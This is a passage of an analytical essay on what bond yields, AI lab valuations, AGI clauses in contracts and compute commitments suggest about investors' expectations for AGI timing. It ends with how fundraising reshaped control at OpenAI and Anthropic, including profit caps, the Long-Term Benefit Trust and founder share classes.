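Yields fell mainly around the releases that led forecasters to expect AGI sooner. Over the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when the forecast shifted more toward an earlier date. The evidence is weaker over the longer window, where six weeks of other news on each side of a release adds noise.

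The falls in bond yields don't depend on any one AI release. That matters because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, and the collapse alone moved bond prices a great deal. Yields still fell when Andrews and Farboodi dropped two or three dates, but the result could lose statistical significance if they dropped the right ones. At long maturities, the falls remained significant after the researchers controlled for economic surprises, market volatility and the mood of the news, and when they took comparison dates from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

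Puzzlingly, yields didn't rise around the 13 releases that pushed the forecast back. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those releases brought mildly good news. On a different Metaculus question, the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around the 13 and 1.3 points around the 17.

### What the falls would mean if the simple model were right

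Andrews and Farboodi used a model like that of Chow and colleagues to estimate what changes in beliefs could explain the falls. They looked at real interest rates for periods starting ten years ahead, when AI might have had time to change the economy. Around the average release, these rates fell by 0.098 percentage points compared with other dates. If σ is 0.5, each point of expected growth adds two points to the rate, so the fall could reflect a drop of 0.049 points in expected annual growth. It could instead reflect a drop of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning either extinction or such abundance that savings no longer matter. Changes in uncertainty about growth seemed to play little part.

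Over all 30 releases, the drops add up to 1.47 points of annual growth or 2.93 points in the yearly probability of extinction or limitless abundance. Both totals are hard to believe. Ordinary growth is 1% a year in Chow and colleagues' example, so losing 1.47 points would leave the economy shrinking. A yearly probability can't drop by 2.93 points unless it starts at least that high, so investors in November 2022 would have had to see about a one-in-four chance of either outcome per decade. News between the releases may have pushed beliefs back up, so the true total could be much smaller. Andrews and Farboodi describe their model's assumptions as implausible and treat the figures as a reason to look for other explanations.

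Comparing ordinary Treasuries with inflation-protected ones (TIPS) shows that changes in the chance of an extreme outcome can't fully explain the bonds' gains. Money is useless after extinction or in limitless abundance, so either outcome would make both kinds of bond worthless. If only the chance of such an outcome had changed, an ordinary Treasury and a TIPS bond maturing on the same day would have gained by the same percentage. But long-dated ordinary Treasuries gained more than TIPS, which suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation.

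### Open models and closed models

All the models in the main sample are closed, so customers can use them but can't download them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) adds open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its sample has 47 releases, 23 of them open. The yield on 30-year Treasuries fell by 13 to 18 basis points around the closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around the open ones. Pooling the two kinds gives a change close to zero.

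The fall in yields around closed model releases is more reliable than the rise around open ones, which was hard to distinguish from the general trend in some tests. The gap between the two held up better. If open releases do raise yields, then AI releases as a whole hardly moved them, and the implausible totals in the simple model mostly disappear.

Björkegren's result also casts doubt on the idea that yields simply follow AGI timelines. Metaculus forecasts shifted by similar amounts around open and closed releases, but yields moved in opposite directions. Across the 47 releases, yield changes differed consistently between open and closed models, but not between releases that moved the forecast earlier and those that moved it later. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, yields still fell around releases that moved the forecast earlier,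 although the evidence was weaker.

The two studies are hard to reconcile because many releases come close together. DeepSeek released its open R1 model on 20 January 2025, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash on 30 January, and OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January. Each release falls within the others' windows. Both studies use a regression to divide the movement in yields among overlapping releases, but this method assumes that the effects add up.

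Björkegren doesn't settle on an explanation. Open models may raise rates because they let many more companies build their own AI systems, and those companies borrow to do it. Closed models may instead concentrate the gains in a few labs and the companies that own them.

### Other explanations for the falls

Investors may have lowered their expectations of growth. Some economists think widespread use of AI could slow growth, but it would be odd for investors to become more pessimistic mainly when forecasters thought AI was advancing faster.

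Another explanation is that AI raises total growth but the gains go to people who already own a lot. Suppose shareholders and workers each spend 50, and AI raises shareholders' spending to 70 but cuts workers' spending to 45. Total spending rises from 100 to 115, but if the people who want safe savings are mostly worried workers, demand for bonds rises and yields fall. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a full model of this kind, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces its main results. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) presents an earlier model in which rates rise instead, because people compete for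 wealth before AI arrives.

Yields may also fall if AI makes wealthy people richer. They save a larger share of their income than others do, so more money would go into safe assets. The bond manager PIMCO suggests instead that households that fear for their jobs save more as a precaution. Like Andrews and Farboodi, PIMCO calculated that yields fell around AI model releases.

The government's finances may matter as well. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an April 2026 post in the newsletter The Two Cents, the economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that faster growth makes government debt safer. Tax revenue rises slightly faster than the economy, because growing incomes move people into higher tax brackets, while spending on pensions and health care responds much less. They cite Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage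 points lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion of revenue and save only $43 billion of mandatory spending. Faster growth has the opposite effect, so Treasury investors gain if AI raises productivity.

Kung, Lustig and Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 70 basis points. Only about a hundredth of a point of extra growth would then be needed to explain the nine-basis-point fall they took from an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study. A fall in yields could therefore mean that investors expect slightly more growth or, in the simple model, noticeably less. Kung, Lustig and Paron warn that Congress might give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

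Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this explanation in other markets. The price of insurance against a US government default showed no consistent change around releases. Corporate bond yields also fell around the releases that brought the AGI forecast forward. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should have widened, and it didn't. This evidence isn't decisive, because AI news could have made corporate debt look safer too. Björkegren's finding also counts against the explanation, since an open model that raised productivity ought to help the government's finances as much as a closed one.

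### What shares did around releases

Studies of shares from late 2026 best fit the explanations in which AI moves wealth from some people to others. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses records from OpenRouter, a service through which customers buy access to more than 400 AI models, to measure how closely each company's share price followed the growth of AI use. Over the five days around releases from leading labs, shares that followed it closely beat those that didn't by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjusting for other known influences on returns. Andrews and Farboodi, by contrast, found no lasting effect on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or on Nvidia. The news may therefore have shifted value between companies more than it raised the value of the market.

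The prices of AI labs can fall when AI advances. A new model close to the best in the world may well bring AGI closer, but it also gives every other lab a new competitor. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) compared the R1 release with the release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese lab Moonshot AI in July 2026. Over two trading days around Kimi K3's release, shares in the rival Chinese labs Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35.1% and 17.1%. Futures linked to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not yet gone public, fell by 5.0% and 1.8%.

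Taboga warns against treating these falls as the effect of Kimi K3 alone. Companies were reporting earnings that week, investors were already marking down chip makers, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. The futures were traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where thin trading can distort prices.

### Why bond prices say little about the people who fund labs

Central banks, pension funds, insurers and commercial banks hold much of the Treasury market, which Kung, Lustig and Paron valued at about $32 trillion. Anthropic's February 2026 funding round raised $30 billion, about a thousandth of that. The funds that bought those shares could all be certain of AGI by 2029 without moving Treasury yields noticeably. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded that March, Halperin, one of Chow's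 co-authors, was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

Thirty releases in three years is also a small sample, and more than half of them came in 2025. All of them came while inflation and central bank policy were moving yields sharply. Another two or three years of releases could easily change the result, as adding open models already has.

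Even if yields responded reliably to news, their response wouldn't show when investors expect AGI. A fall of ten basis points shows that some belief changed, but not what investors believed before or after. In principle, bonds of different maturities could reveal a date. If investors expected explosive growth to begin in 2035, interest rates for the years after 2035 should be much higher than for the years before. But around the releases that brought the forecast forward, yields fell by broadly similar amounts at most maturities, which doesn't point to any particular year.

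The direct effect on labs is also small. A lab that had borrowed the full $42 billion Broadcom has offered Anthropic would pay about $3.8 billion a year in interest at 9%, and a release that lowered its borrowing costs by ten basis points would save it about $42 million a year. The effect would be much larger if bond investors became confident that growth would be explosive. Real interest rates might then rise to 20% or more, and a discount rate that high speeds up the race in Gan's model.

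## What funding rounds and share prices show about expected AGI dates

A lab's share price reflects both investors' beliefs about when AGI will arrive and their expectations for the lab's software business. An investor who expects the lab to sell a great deal of software could therefore pay the same as one who expects it to build AGI by 2029. Share prices still seem to be better evidence of beliefs about AGI timing than government bond prices, because AGI would change the value of a lab's shares far more.

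### What investors have paid

The table compares each lab's valuation with its revenue at the time. For Anthropic, I generally multiplied revenue in the quarter of each deal by four. The exceptions are the March 2025 figure, which doubles revenue for the first half of that year, and the November 2026 figure, which uses revenue from the quarter before the listing. The quarterly figures come mainly from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic's final figure for the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, slightly more than the $16.8 billion that the press first reported.

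| Date | Lab | Valuation | Revenue per year | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $61.5 billion | $2.3 billion | 27 |
| Spring 2025 | OpenAI | $260 billion | No public accounts | – |
| Spring 2025 | Safe Superintelligence | $32 billion | None | – |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $183 billion | $5.5 billion | 33 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $380 billion | $19 billion | 20 |
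| March 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion | No public accounts | – |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $965 billion | $46 billion | 21 |
| June 2026 | SpaceX, including xAI | $1.77 trillion | Mixed with rockets | – |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, at its IPO price | $1.49 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |

OpenAI is hard to compare with Anthropic because it has not published accounts. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic had 37 cents of annual revenue for every dollar it had raised, against 16 cents for OpenAI. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warns that Anthropic's revenue looks larger relative to its rivals' because it reports gross revenue and they report net. SpaceX's price does not show how investors valued xAI alone, because they were also paying for its rocket business.

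Anthropic's valuation stayed at 20 to 22 times its revenue throughout 2026. It raised $65 billion in May (Anthropic, 2026) and about $118 billion in November through its listing and an accompanying private sale. Excluding the money raised in November, its valuation rose 42% between the two deals, while quarterly revenue rose 47%. During those months, OpenAI's leaders began to refer to AGI's arrival. If investors had come to expect AGI much sooner, the valuation would probably have risen faster than revenue.

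That isn't conclusive. Anthropic told investors that it expected its growth to slow, which on its own should have lowered the ratio, so hopes for AGI may have risen even though the ratio held steady. On the other hand, investors had reportedly expected a $2 trillion valuation over the summer (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). AI shares fell that autumn, and the company listed at about a quarter less, just as lab leaders were talking most confidently about AGI.

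### Why Anthropic had two valuations

*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $97 a day later, but *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put the value at $1.3 trillion, because the two figures use different share counts.

Anthropic expected to have about 13.09 billion shares after the offering (Singh, 2026, *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*). It sold about 300 million more than planned, bringing the count to roughly 13.4 billion. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put the company's fully diluted value at about $1.4 trillion at a price of $78, which implies 18 billion shares. "Fully diluted" means that the count also includes options, stock units and other securities that could become shares.

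| Shares counted | At $83, the IPO price | At $97, the first day's close |
|---|---|---|
| 13.4 billion outstanding | $1.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 18 billion fully diluted | $1.5 trillion | $1.7 trillion |

Valuations in private funding rounds usually include options too, so the fully diluted figure is the fairer comparison with May's $965 billion. Using the smaller share count would lower the November ratio from 22 to 16 and wrongly suggest that investors had lost much of their enthusiasm since May.

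### What a price of $965 billion implies

Suppose a lab is worth $965 billion, and investors think it would be worth $600 billion as an ordinary software business. If AGI arrives, the lab will be worth $10 trillion on that day. Investors want a return of 15% a year, so $10 trillion in three years is worth about $6.6 trillion to them today, and $10 trillion in ten years about $2.5 trillion.

The price should be an average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probability:

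price = (1 − p) × B + p × A / (1 + r)^T

Here p is the chance of AGI, B is the value of the ordinary business, A is the lab's value with AGI, r is the return investors want and T is the number of years until AGI. Solving for p gives:

p = (price − B) / (A / (1 + r)^T − B)

If AGI comes in three years, p is 365 divided by 5,975, or about 6%. If it comes in ten years, p is 365 divided by 1,872, or about 20%. An investor who sees a 6% chance of AGI in three years would pay the same price as one who sees a 20% chance in ten years, so investors' expected timelines can't be inferred from the price alone.

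The answers also change a great deal with the other assumptions, none of which an outsider can observe:

| Assumption changed | Implied chance, AGI in 3 years | Implied chance, AGI in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 20% |
| Ordinary business worth $400 billion | 9% | 27% |
| Ordinary business worth $800 billion | 3% | 10% |
| AGI makes the lab worth $5 trillion | 14% | 57% |
| AGI makes the lab worth $30 trillion | 2% | 5% |
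| Investors want 10% a year | 5% | 11% |
| Investors want 25% a year | 8% | 77% |

A price can still rule out some beliefs. To an investor who wants a 30% annual return, a guaranteed $10 trillion in ten years is worth $725 billion today, so even certainty of AGI in ten years would not by itself justify paying $965 billion. An investor with that target who buys anyway must expect AGI sooner or think the ordinary business is worth more than $600 billion.

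The chance in the formula is the chance that AGI arrives and this lab's shareholders collect the $10 trillion, not the chance of AGI alone. If investors think the lab has a one-in-three chance of being the winner, the implied chance of AGI itself rises to about 18% in three years or 59% in ten. If the lab issues enough new shares before AGI to halve the stake of today's shareholders, AGI is worth $5 trillion to them, and the implied chances are those in the $5 trillion row.

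Changes in price are ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose investors see a 20% chance of AGI and move its date from ten years away to five. The lab's value rises from about $970 billion to $1.47 trillion. It would rise just as much if they kept the original date but decided that the ordinary business was worth $1.2 trillion, about twice as much as before. Investors could plausibly make such a change for Anthropic, whose revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026. Its second-quarter operating profit was $974 million, above the $559 million it had projected, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026).

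### A lab with nothing to sell

The calculation is simpler for Safe Superintelligence because it has no ordinary business. The company, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, says its first and only product will be superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Assuming the same $10 trillion prize and 15% return, its spring 2025 valuation of $32 billion implies a 0.5% chance of success if the payoff comes in three years, or 1.3% if it comes in ten.

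*Finance and AI Timelines*, an online essay from that spring, uses this price to argue that investors were mostly not betting on AGI. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence had similar chances of building it, hopes for AGI should add a similar amount to each lab's value, at most $32 billion. That was 12% of OpenAI's valuation and about half of Anthropic's. The essay attributes the rest of OpenAI's premium to ChatGPT's brand and enormous user base.

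The assumption of equal chances is doubtful because Safe Superintelligence had much less computing power than OpenAI, and investors may have thought its chances were lower. Its price could also include the hope that a larger company would buy it for its staff, which would further reduce the part that reflects expectations about AGI. The essay claims that Nvidia, its other main example, would be worthless once AI could design chips. But customers would still need chips right away, and Nvidia might profit for years before anybody replaced it.

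The essay was right that valuations depend on products. Anthropic was worth about a quarter as much as OpenAI in spring 2025 and passed it in May 2026, after a year of very fast growth in sales to businesses. But the essay also predicted that investors would push labs to make money within 12 to 18 months, which would slow progress toward AGI because a superhuman AI researcher is not a profitable product.

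Futurum Group credits Anthropic's growth mainly to business customers and to Claude Code, a programming tool. AI that writes software is both a profitable product and a step toward AI that does AI research. Investors who care only about next year's sales therefore fund much of the same work as investors who expect AGI, so a lab can race toward AGI with money from people who don't believe in it.

### Contracts that mention AGI

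A contract in which money or rights depend on AGI would be better evidence of expected AGI dates than a price, and OpenAI had such a contract with Microsoft, its largest early backer. Under their original agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test for AGI, which was the ability to earn about $100 billion in profits.

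Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim to have reached AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, and OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. In April 2026 they changed the terms again, so the payments now run until 2030, up to a total cap, whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI.

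The October 2025 version of the agreement gave OpenAI a reason to want AGI declared early and Microsoft a reason to want it declared late, so neither company's public view of AGI would have been disinterested. A commenter on *Finance and AI Timelines* put the share of revenue that OpenAI owed Microsoft at 20%. At that rate, a lab with $50 billion in annual sales would save $10 billion a year once the panel agreed that it had built AGI.

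The AGI clause in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is limited evidence of when Microsoft expected AGI. Microsoft originally agreed that its rights would end when OpenAI reached AGI, which suggests that it either thought AGI was distant or expected to renegotiate. By October 2025 it thought AGI before 2032 was likely enough to bargain over, but companies also bargain over events they consider unlikely.

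Other investors tie their money to results that can be checked without a panel of experts, as Google and AMD did with their revenue and chip milestones for Anthropic. Even an investor who is sure that AGI is close has good reason to base a contract on revenue, so contractual deadlines mostly push a lab to sell more.

### Bills that come due with or without AGI

By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total before its IPO and had $131 billion in cash. Anthropic says the IPO brought in $91.6 billion and the private sale $26 billion. Added to the earlier cash, that makes about $249 billion before fees.

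Anthropic's commitments are much larger. Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion in late October. The company's November filings raised the total to $895.4 billion and then to $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute and related infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule.

| Anthropic in late 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
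| Cash, including the listing proceeds | $249 billion |
| Revenue at the third-quarter rate | $68 billion a year |
| Commitments due by September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| Commitments due by the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion |
| Commitments due from 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion |

Anthropic also reported a $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026, but little of that was cash. Most of it came from notes that convert into shares. As Anthropic's share price rose, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss.

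If Anthropic's revenue never grew again, the company would collect about $288 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030. Together with its cash, that would cover its commitments for those years and leave about $20 billion a year for salaries and everything else. If revenue fell by a third and stayed there, revenue and cash together would not cover the commitments. Customers could cut their spending that much fairly quickly, since in June they had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future service, according to Kahn, although Anthropic has been trying to move large customers to multi-year deals with minimum payments.

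Fixed commitments also make delay more expensive, whether or not investors expect AGI soon. Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion a month and need $500 million of compute to serve, which is close to Anthropic's current ratio of more than two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute. If the lab rented compute by the hour, a month's delay would cost it $500 million, because it would lose the revenue but not have to pay for the compute. If it has already committed to pay for the compute, the delay costs the full $1 billion.

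Anthropic buys much of its compute on terms like these. According to Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver that capacity.

Prepaid compute could help safety work if a lab had idle chips, because the lab could test a finished model for another month at almost no extra cost. But in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had too few chips. It spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which costs much more than compute under its long contracts, and this was a main reason it went from an operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss in the third. While chips are that scarce, a lab could use any chip its safety team uses to earn money instead.

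Investors' beliefs still matter because they help determine how much a lab can promise to spend. Suppliers would probably not accept $900 billion of promises from a company with $68 billion in annual revenue unless they expected its sales to grow enormously or investors to keep funding it. Once the lab has signed, it owes the money even if investors change their minds, so the optimism of 2026 will affect Anthropic's finances for years.

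### Spending as a forecast

Some forecasters treat this kind of spending as evidence about AGI. Sarma and colleagues list capital investment among the few inputs with real predictive value, because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game."

But Anthropic's spending looks more like a forecast of sales. To keep earning two dollars for every dollar of compute, it would need roughly $900 billion of revenue in total by the end of 2030, or an average of about $210 billion a year. That is three times its current rate, but its third-quarter revenue was twelve times as large as a year earlier. It could reach that level by selling better versions of its existing products.

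Anthropic's compute commitments also seem to show little about how likely it thinks AGI is. In December 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it ordered too little capacity and might be unable to pay if it ordered too much. He said it therefore plans around a slow-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts. If so, its commitments roughly reflect what it expects to earn in that scenario. They don't show how likely it thinks AGI is because AGI would be among the best outcomes.

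The people who make these bets also have unequal amounts at risk. A chip maker that invests in a lab gets some of its money back as orders. Executives with large shareholdings gain a lot if the bet succeeds and lose at most their shares if it fails, while outsiders bear part of the harm from a disaster. Their financial stakes therefore make their forecasts more careful about demand for AI than about its dangers.

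It's also unclear which milestone the spending would predict. In the survey of researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and, according to Sarma and colleagues, 2116 for the full automation of labor. An AI company can make a great deal of money long before either date.

### Whether labs announce short timelines to raise money

Labs' need for money could also shape what they say about AGI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives a theoretical account of how this might work. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" is a promise to transform civilization at some undefined time in the future, so nobody can show that it has failed. The vagueness lets investors with very different hopes back the same company, and fear of missing out makes them hurry. Their money then makes the promise look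 more credible.

The paper draws on statements by AGI's promoters, but it doesn't establish that labs announce earlier dates when they need cash. That is hard to check when a lab raises money often. Amodei made his prediction about models matching Nobel laureates in January 2026, a month before Anthropic raised $30 billion. Anthropic also raised money in March 2025, September 2025, May 2026 and November 2026. About 60% of the time between the first and last of these deals fell within the three months before a deal, so most predictions made at random times in that period would also have looked suspiciously well timed.

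People with no shares to sell have also moved their forecasts earlier. Sarma and colleagues found the same shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. But these forecasts aren't fully independent of the labs. Forecasters read the labs' announcements, and the money a lab raises with a bold prediction buys compute, which is an input to the models. That compute could also help make the lab's prediction come true.

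Deep hype also describes some labs better than others. It fits Safe Superintelligence in 2025, when the company had a valuation but no product. It fits Anthropic less well, since buyers of its shares in November 2026 could read detailed accounts for three quarters of that year. A prediction for the next one to two years, like Amodei's, is also not vague, because anybody will be able to check it by 2028.

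A better test would compare lab leaders' public forecasts with the ones they use to make decisions. A little of this evidence is available for Anthropic. Amodei described the cautious compute plan in December 2025 and made the Nobel laureate prediction a month later. The two are compatible, since a company can expect rapid progress and still prepare for disappointing sales. But Anthropic was apparently unwilling to risk insolvency by betting on the faster timeline.

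## How raising capital has changed who controls the labs

Amodei's cautious plan for buying compute protects Anthropic only while people who agree with it run the company. Since 2019 several labs have rewritten their rules on who controls them, often to raise money. OpenAI's investors got rid of a cap on their profits, although a charity kept the right to choose the directors. Anthropic's founders gained votes when the company sold shares to the public. xAI dropped its legal commitment to a public purpose and later became part of a rocket company.

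### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Donations couldn't pay for the compute it wanted, so in 2019 it created a company that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit humanity, so it could put that mission ahead of investors' returns.

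The board tried to use that control in November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman for not being consistently candid with the directors. Investors had no vote, but Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also stood to lose money, because investors were about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

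Investors then began to make their funding conditional on OpenAI changing its structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't convert within two years. In April 2025 SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, announced that it would arrange up to $40 billion, part of it from other investors, but only $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

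OpenAI had first planned to end the nonprofit's control. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, it gave up that part of the plan in May 2025. In October it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. SoftBank paid the rest of its investment by the end of December even though the nonprofit stayed in control, so it seems to have cared more about uncapped shares than about who appointed the board.

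The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim on profits above the caps and received about 26% of the company's shares. OpenAI never published all its caps, so it isn't possible to say exactly what the Foundation lost. But suppose the caps had allowed investors and staff $1 trillion in total, that they were paid first, and that nobody's stake changed afterwards:

| What OpenAI turns out to be worth | Nonprofit's share with caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
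|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these numbers, the Foundation does better if OpenAI becomes a successful software company, and investors do much better if it builds something worth $10 trillion. The Foundation will also get more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, which would give it back part of the difference. An investor who thought a $10 trillion outcome impossible would have had less reason to oppose the cap. But this is weak evidence that investors took such outcomes seriously, because they had other reasons to oppose it. Later investors had lower caps than the first ones, so a cap could have cost them money even without AGI, and ordinary shares are much easier to sell on a stock market.

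The Foundation can still appoint and remove all the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee, which reviews OpenAI's models, is still a committee of the Foundation and can require changes to a model or halt its release. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

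These powers are strong on paper, and OpenAI promised the two attorneys general that it would keep them. Their weakness is that nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company when the deal closed. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, would not serve on the company's board, but most of the directors could still be supervising themselves.

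### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start and added a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the number of directors the trust could elect was to rise over time and as the company raised more money. By Zinner's account, the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026.

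Until Anthropic's IPO, investors had their own board seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the board as of early October. Holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that private investors usually buy, elected one director, and some issues of new shares would have triggered compensation for existing investors unless that director approved. After the listing, all shareholders who can vote on general matters elect three directors together, and the founders hold most of that vote.

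Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the co-founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
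| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

At the listing, the co-founders owned about an eighth of the outstanding shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that their Class F share gives them a majority of the votes however many new shares Anthropic sells, and that they could keep that majority after giving away 98% of their stock. Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven can decide how to cast the share's votes. If no four agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company.

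The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the extra votes were meant to protect the founders from outside shareholders. Buyers accepted this fairly easily, and the shares sold above the planned price range. Before the sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors would pay less for a benefit corporation. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) had given Anthropic a governance score of 8.0, which it said could change to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5 depending on the details of founder control and the trust. Founder control is also common now. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's findings that 41% of American IPOs in 2025 had more than one class of share, against about 10% over the previous 45 years, and that technology companies with such shares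 had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years.

Protection from shareholders makes a company safer only if its founders are more careful than its shareholders. For years, Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through extra votes, resisted shareholder activists who raised concerns about child safety on its services. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle child-safety complaints, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

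### How independent the trust is

The trustees choose their own successors, serve renewable one-year terms and can remove the directors they elect. In late October they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The trust has less power than its majority on the board suggests. Anthropic says in its S-1 that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They mostly influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. Zinner says one of the trust's four board seats needs an additional approval, so the trustees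 might not be able to fill a majority of the board alone.

People have disagreed for years about who could overrule the trustees, partly because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online critique, argued that shareholders could apparently change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found that changing the charter's provisions on the trust required a large shareholder vote and the approval of 75% of the board. On a full board of seven, that would have required six directors, including at least three of the trust's four.

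The charter in force in early October 2026 was stricter. loops found no provision in it that let shareholders override the trust without its consent, and concluded that any such provision must be in the unpublished agreement. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed but reported that the trust could block major decisions.

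Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's S-1 that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. If he is right, the IPO moved the final say from investors to the people who work there. Employees may care more about safety than investors do, but many also own shares and gain from a fast release.

### A vote on delaying a model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would bring in $1 billion a month. Its testers find that the model sometimes helps with cyberattacks and ask for three more months, which would cost $3 billion in sales. Shareholders hear of the delay and propose a resolution asking for immediate release.

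Amazon and Google can't vote on the resolution to release the model because their shares are Class N. Suppose 90% of the Class A votes favor release. That is 44.9% of the total, so the resolution fails if the founders vote their 50.1% against it. It would fail even with every Class A vote in favor. But if three founders want to release the model, three want to wait and one won't choose, the Class F share follows the public vote, and the resolution passes with 90%.

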